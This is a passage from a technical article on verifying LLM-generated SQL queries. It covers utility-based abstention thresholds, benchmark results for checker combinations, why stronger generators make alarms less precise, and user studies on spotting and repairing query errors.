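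An evidence-violation check could provide the missing permission, because its objection identifies the condition and the clause. Software could then allow one new filter on `status` and require the average, the table and the department filter to stay unchanged. Guo and colleagues did not test this combination, but their design lets a team add a new kind of repair by specifying the rule, the possible edits and the parts that may change.

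### When an answer is worth showing

A system abstains when it returns no answer because the checker rates the query as unreliable. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. A system can usually raise one by lowering the other, so comparing two systems requires deciding how harmful a wrong answer is.

Alrashed and colleagues use a utility score from an earlier benchmark called TrustSQL. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *X* points, and an abstention scores zero. Over *N* questions,

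$$U_X = \frac{n_{\text{right}} - X \cdot n_{\text{wrong}}}{N}.$$

The best rule for a single query follows from this score. If the query has a probability *p* of being right, showing its answer earns *p* − *X*(1 − *p*) points on average, and withholding it earns nothing. The system should therefore show the answer only when

$$p - X(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{X}{1+X}.$$

The threshold is 50% when a wrong answer is as harmful as a right one is useful (*X* = 1), 67% for *X* = 2, 80% for *X* = 4 and 90% for *X* = 9. A company that shows only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right is in effect treating one wrong answer as equal to nine right ones. The rule also needs a calibrated probability, and the raw scores of the judges described earlier were too high.

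A yes-or-no checker gives no probability for a single query, but the rule still applies to the rejected queries as a group. Withholding them all raises the score if *X* is greater than the number of correct queries in the group divided by the number of wrong ones.

### What abstention achieved in tests

Alrashed and colleagues applied this score to their three checks on questions from BIRD, Spider and KaggleDBQA. The column for *X* = 5 follows from their published coverage and accuracy:

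| The system shows the answer if | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Utility, *X* = 1 | Utility, *X* = 2 | Utility, *X* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it has one (no check) | 100% | 73.0% | 0.46 | 0.19 | −0.62 |
| the direct check accepts | 89.5% | 76.4% | 0.47 | 0.26 | −0.37 |
| the synthetic-data check accepts | 72.2% | 79.5% | 0.43 | 0.28 | −0.17 |
| either of those two accepts | 94.2% | 75.4% | 0.48 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
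| all three checks accept | 59.2% | 83.1% | 0.39 | 0.29 | −0.01 |

Requiring all three checks to accept an answer cut wrong answers from 270 to about 100 per 1,000 questions. It withheld 408 answers in total, about 238 of which were right. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if wrong answers do little harm.

At *X* = 5, every row has a negative score, so a system that never answered would do better, scoring zero. Even the strictest combination is right only 83.1% of the time, just short of the 83.3% that *X* = 5 requires. When errors matter this much, these checks can't make this generator safe to use without a person reviewing the answers. The faulty reference queries in these benchmarks affect all of the figures, so a team should set its own threshold using labels it has checked.

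Richardson started with a much weaker generator, which was right on 45.1% of the questions, and combined all the available signals into one score. For each target error rate, half of the questions set the threshold and the other half tested it:

| Target error rate | Questions answered | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 40% | 58% | 38% |

Agreement among the model's samples could not meet any of these targets. The combined score met them, but at a 20% target it left 91% of the questions unanswered. The 14% error rate is also uncertain because it comes from only about 36 answers.

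A stricter method for setting the threshold guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the true error rate stays within the target. It could give this guarantee only for the 40% target, at which the system answered just 16% of the questions.

Labelled queries from the company's own database can improve coverage. At the 20% target, Richardson's small trained classifier answered 21% of the questions on databases included in its training data, compared with 9% for GPT-4o as judge.

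### Why better generators produce worse alarms

Take 1,000 generated queries and the direct check from Alrashed and colleagues' tests, with its false acceptance rate of 0.775 and false rejection rate of 0.062. Suppose first that 730 of the queries are right, and then that a better generator gets 950 right:

| | 730 right | 950 right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries rejected | 61 | 11 |
| Right queries rejected | 45 | 59 |
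| Share of alarms that are real | 57% | 16% |
| Accuracy without the check | 73.0% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy of the answers shown | 76.6% | 95.8% |
| Withholding pays off if *X* is above | 0.7 | 5.2 |

As in the earlier example of precision, the share of alarms that are real falls even though the check is unchanged. When 950 answers are right, the system withholds 59 correct answers to stop 11 wrong ones, which makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as a right one does good.

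For half of its alarms to be real at that level, the check could reject no more than 1.2% of the correct queries while still catching as many wrong ones as it does now. Rejecting a query only when all three checks reject it lowers the false rejection rate to 1.2%. But this rule rejects only about 4 of the 50 wrong queries, along with 11 correct ones, so 27% of its alarms are real.

The calculation assumes that the check's error rates stay the same, which may be optimistic. In SQLens, the evidence-violation signal had a precision of 91% on DIN-SQL's queries, 61% of which were wrong, but only 43% on CHESS's queries, 32% of which were wrong. The lower share of wrong queries would by itself have reduced precision only to about 76%. The rest of the drop suggests that a better generator's remaining errors are harder to tell from correct SQL, although the signal flagged only about 14 CHESS queries.

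Automatic repair or abstention based on a checker's alarms may therefore do more harm than good with a better generator, even if it was justified with an old one. The checker can still be useful if an alarm leads to something less harmful than a lost answer, such as a short note to the user.

### When to ask the user

The right response depends on what the checker flags. In the question about active employees in Sales, the evidence defines "active", so the system doesn't need to ask the user what it means. It should repair the query and show the condition it applied beside the answer.

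If a user asks "What is the average salary in Sales?" and the checker suspects that they want only current staff, the system should ask them, because the wording doesn't settle this and the user knows what they meant. If the checker rejects a query but can't name the clause at fault, a question to the user would be too vague to help, so it is better to withhold the answer.

Before asking the user, the system can run the query with and without the doubtful condition. If both versions return the same number, the user's reply would not change today's answer, and the system only needs to mention its assumption briefly. If they return 50,000 and 55,000, the system can show both figures and explain that the lower one includes an inactive employee, so the user can decide without reading SQL.

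Alrashed and colleagues also argue that a system should treat an ambiguous question differently from one that the data cannot answer. For an ambiguous question, it could return a result for each plausible reading or ask which one the user meant. They suggest using conflicting results from the synthetic-data check to explain the difference. They point out that a rejection often means the generator failed on a clear question, so just telling the user to rephrase may be misleading.

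The threshold for showing an answer also applies after the user has replied. At *X* = 2, asking is better than withholding only if more than 67% of the resulting answers are right. That percentage depends on how well people judge a query they are shown.

### How often users catch the error

People miss many errors when nothing flags them. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 BIRD tasks to 20 people who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial text-to-SQL tool that was based on GPT-4o and displayed its SQL in an editor. The other ten wrote their queries by hand. Every task came with a hint about the columns and conditions to use.

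The tool's users spent 31% less time per query but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote SQL by hand. With so few participants, this 18-point gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). It also shrinks to 14 points without one participant whose tool kept timing out.

Of the tool users' 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One task was to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten tool users submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

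The users' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Four tool users, recorded thinking aloud, got 57% of tasks right when they had expressed satisfaction and 38% when they hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Among seven people who wrote SQL by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. A button for confirming an answer may therefore add little protection unless it shows users what to check.

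Explaining the query does not always help people repair it either. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), 26 people with varying knowledge of SQL tried to repair incorrect queries. They succeeded 55% of the time by editing the SQL directly, 56% with step-by-step explanations, 60% with a diagram and 53% with a dialogue. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the dialogue took the longest.

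The dialogue is the closest of these methods to asking about one doubtful condition, because the user confirms individual columns and conditions. For faults in the `WHERE` clause, people using the dialogue succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 40% to 42% for the other methods, but this difference could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). When the researchers sorted the same errors by meaning instead of by clause, the dialogue had the lowest success rate on condition errors, at 27%.

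*SQLucid* (2024) describes a tool with a more promising result. It explains the query in steps, highlights how the user's words correspond to the SQL, and lets the user change the query by editing the explanation. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that in a study with 30 participants, its users completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 56% for users of the older dialogue tool and 67% for users of an older tool with step-by-step explanations. Editing the explanation directly may have made the difference, since explanations alone had little effect in the 2024 repair study.

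Asking can also reveal a reading that the user had not considered. The system in *PleaSQLarify* (2026) identifies the choices that would best distinguish between the possible queries and has the user settle them one at a time. The 12 study participants discovered interpretations they had not anticipated and felt more in control of the results.

These experiments leave open how users respond to mistaken objections from a checker, which matters most when the generator is good. To find out, a team can use the test sets described earlier to show colleagues a mix of correct queries and queries with a deleted condition. One group sees the checker's real objections and another sees none, and the team compares their decisions. It should count both the wrong queries that people correct and the correct queries that they spoil after a mistaken objection.
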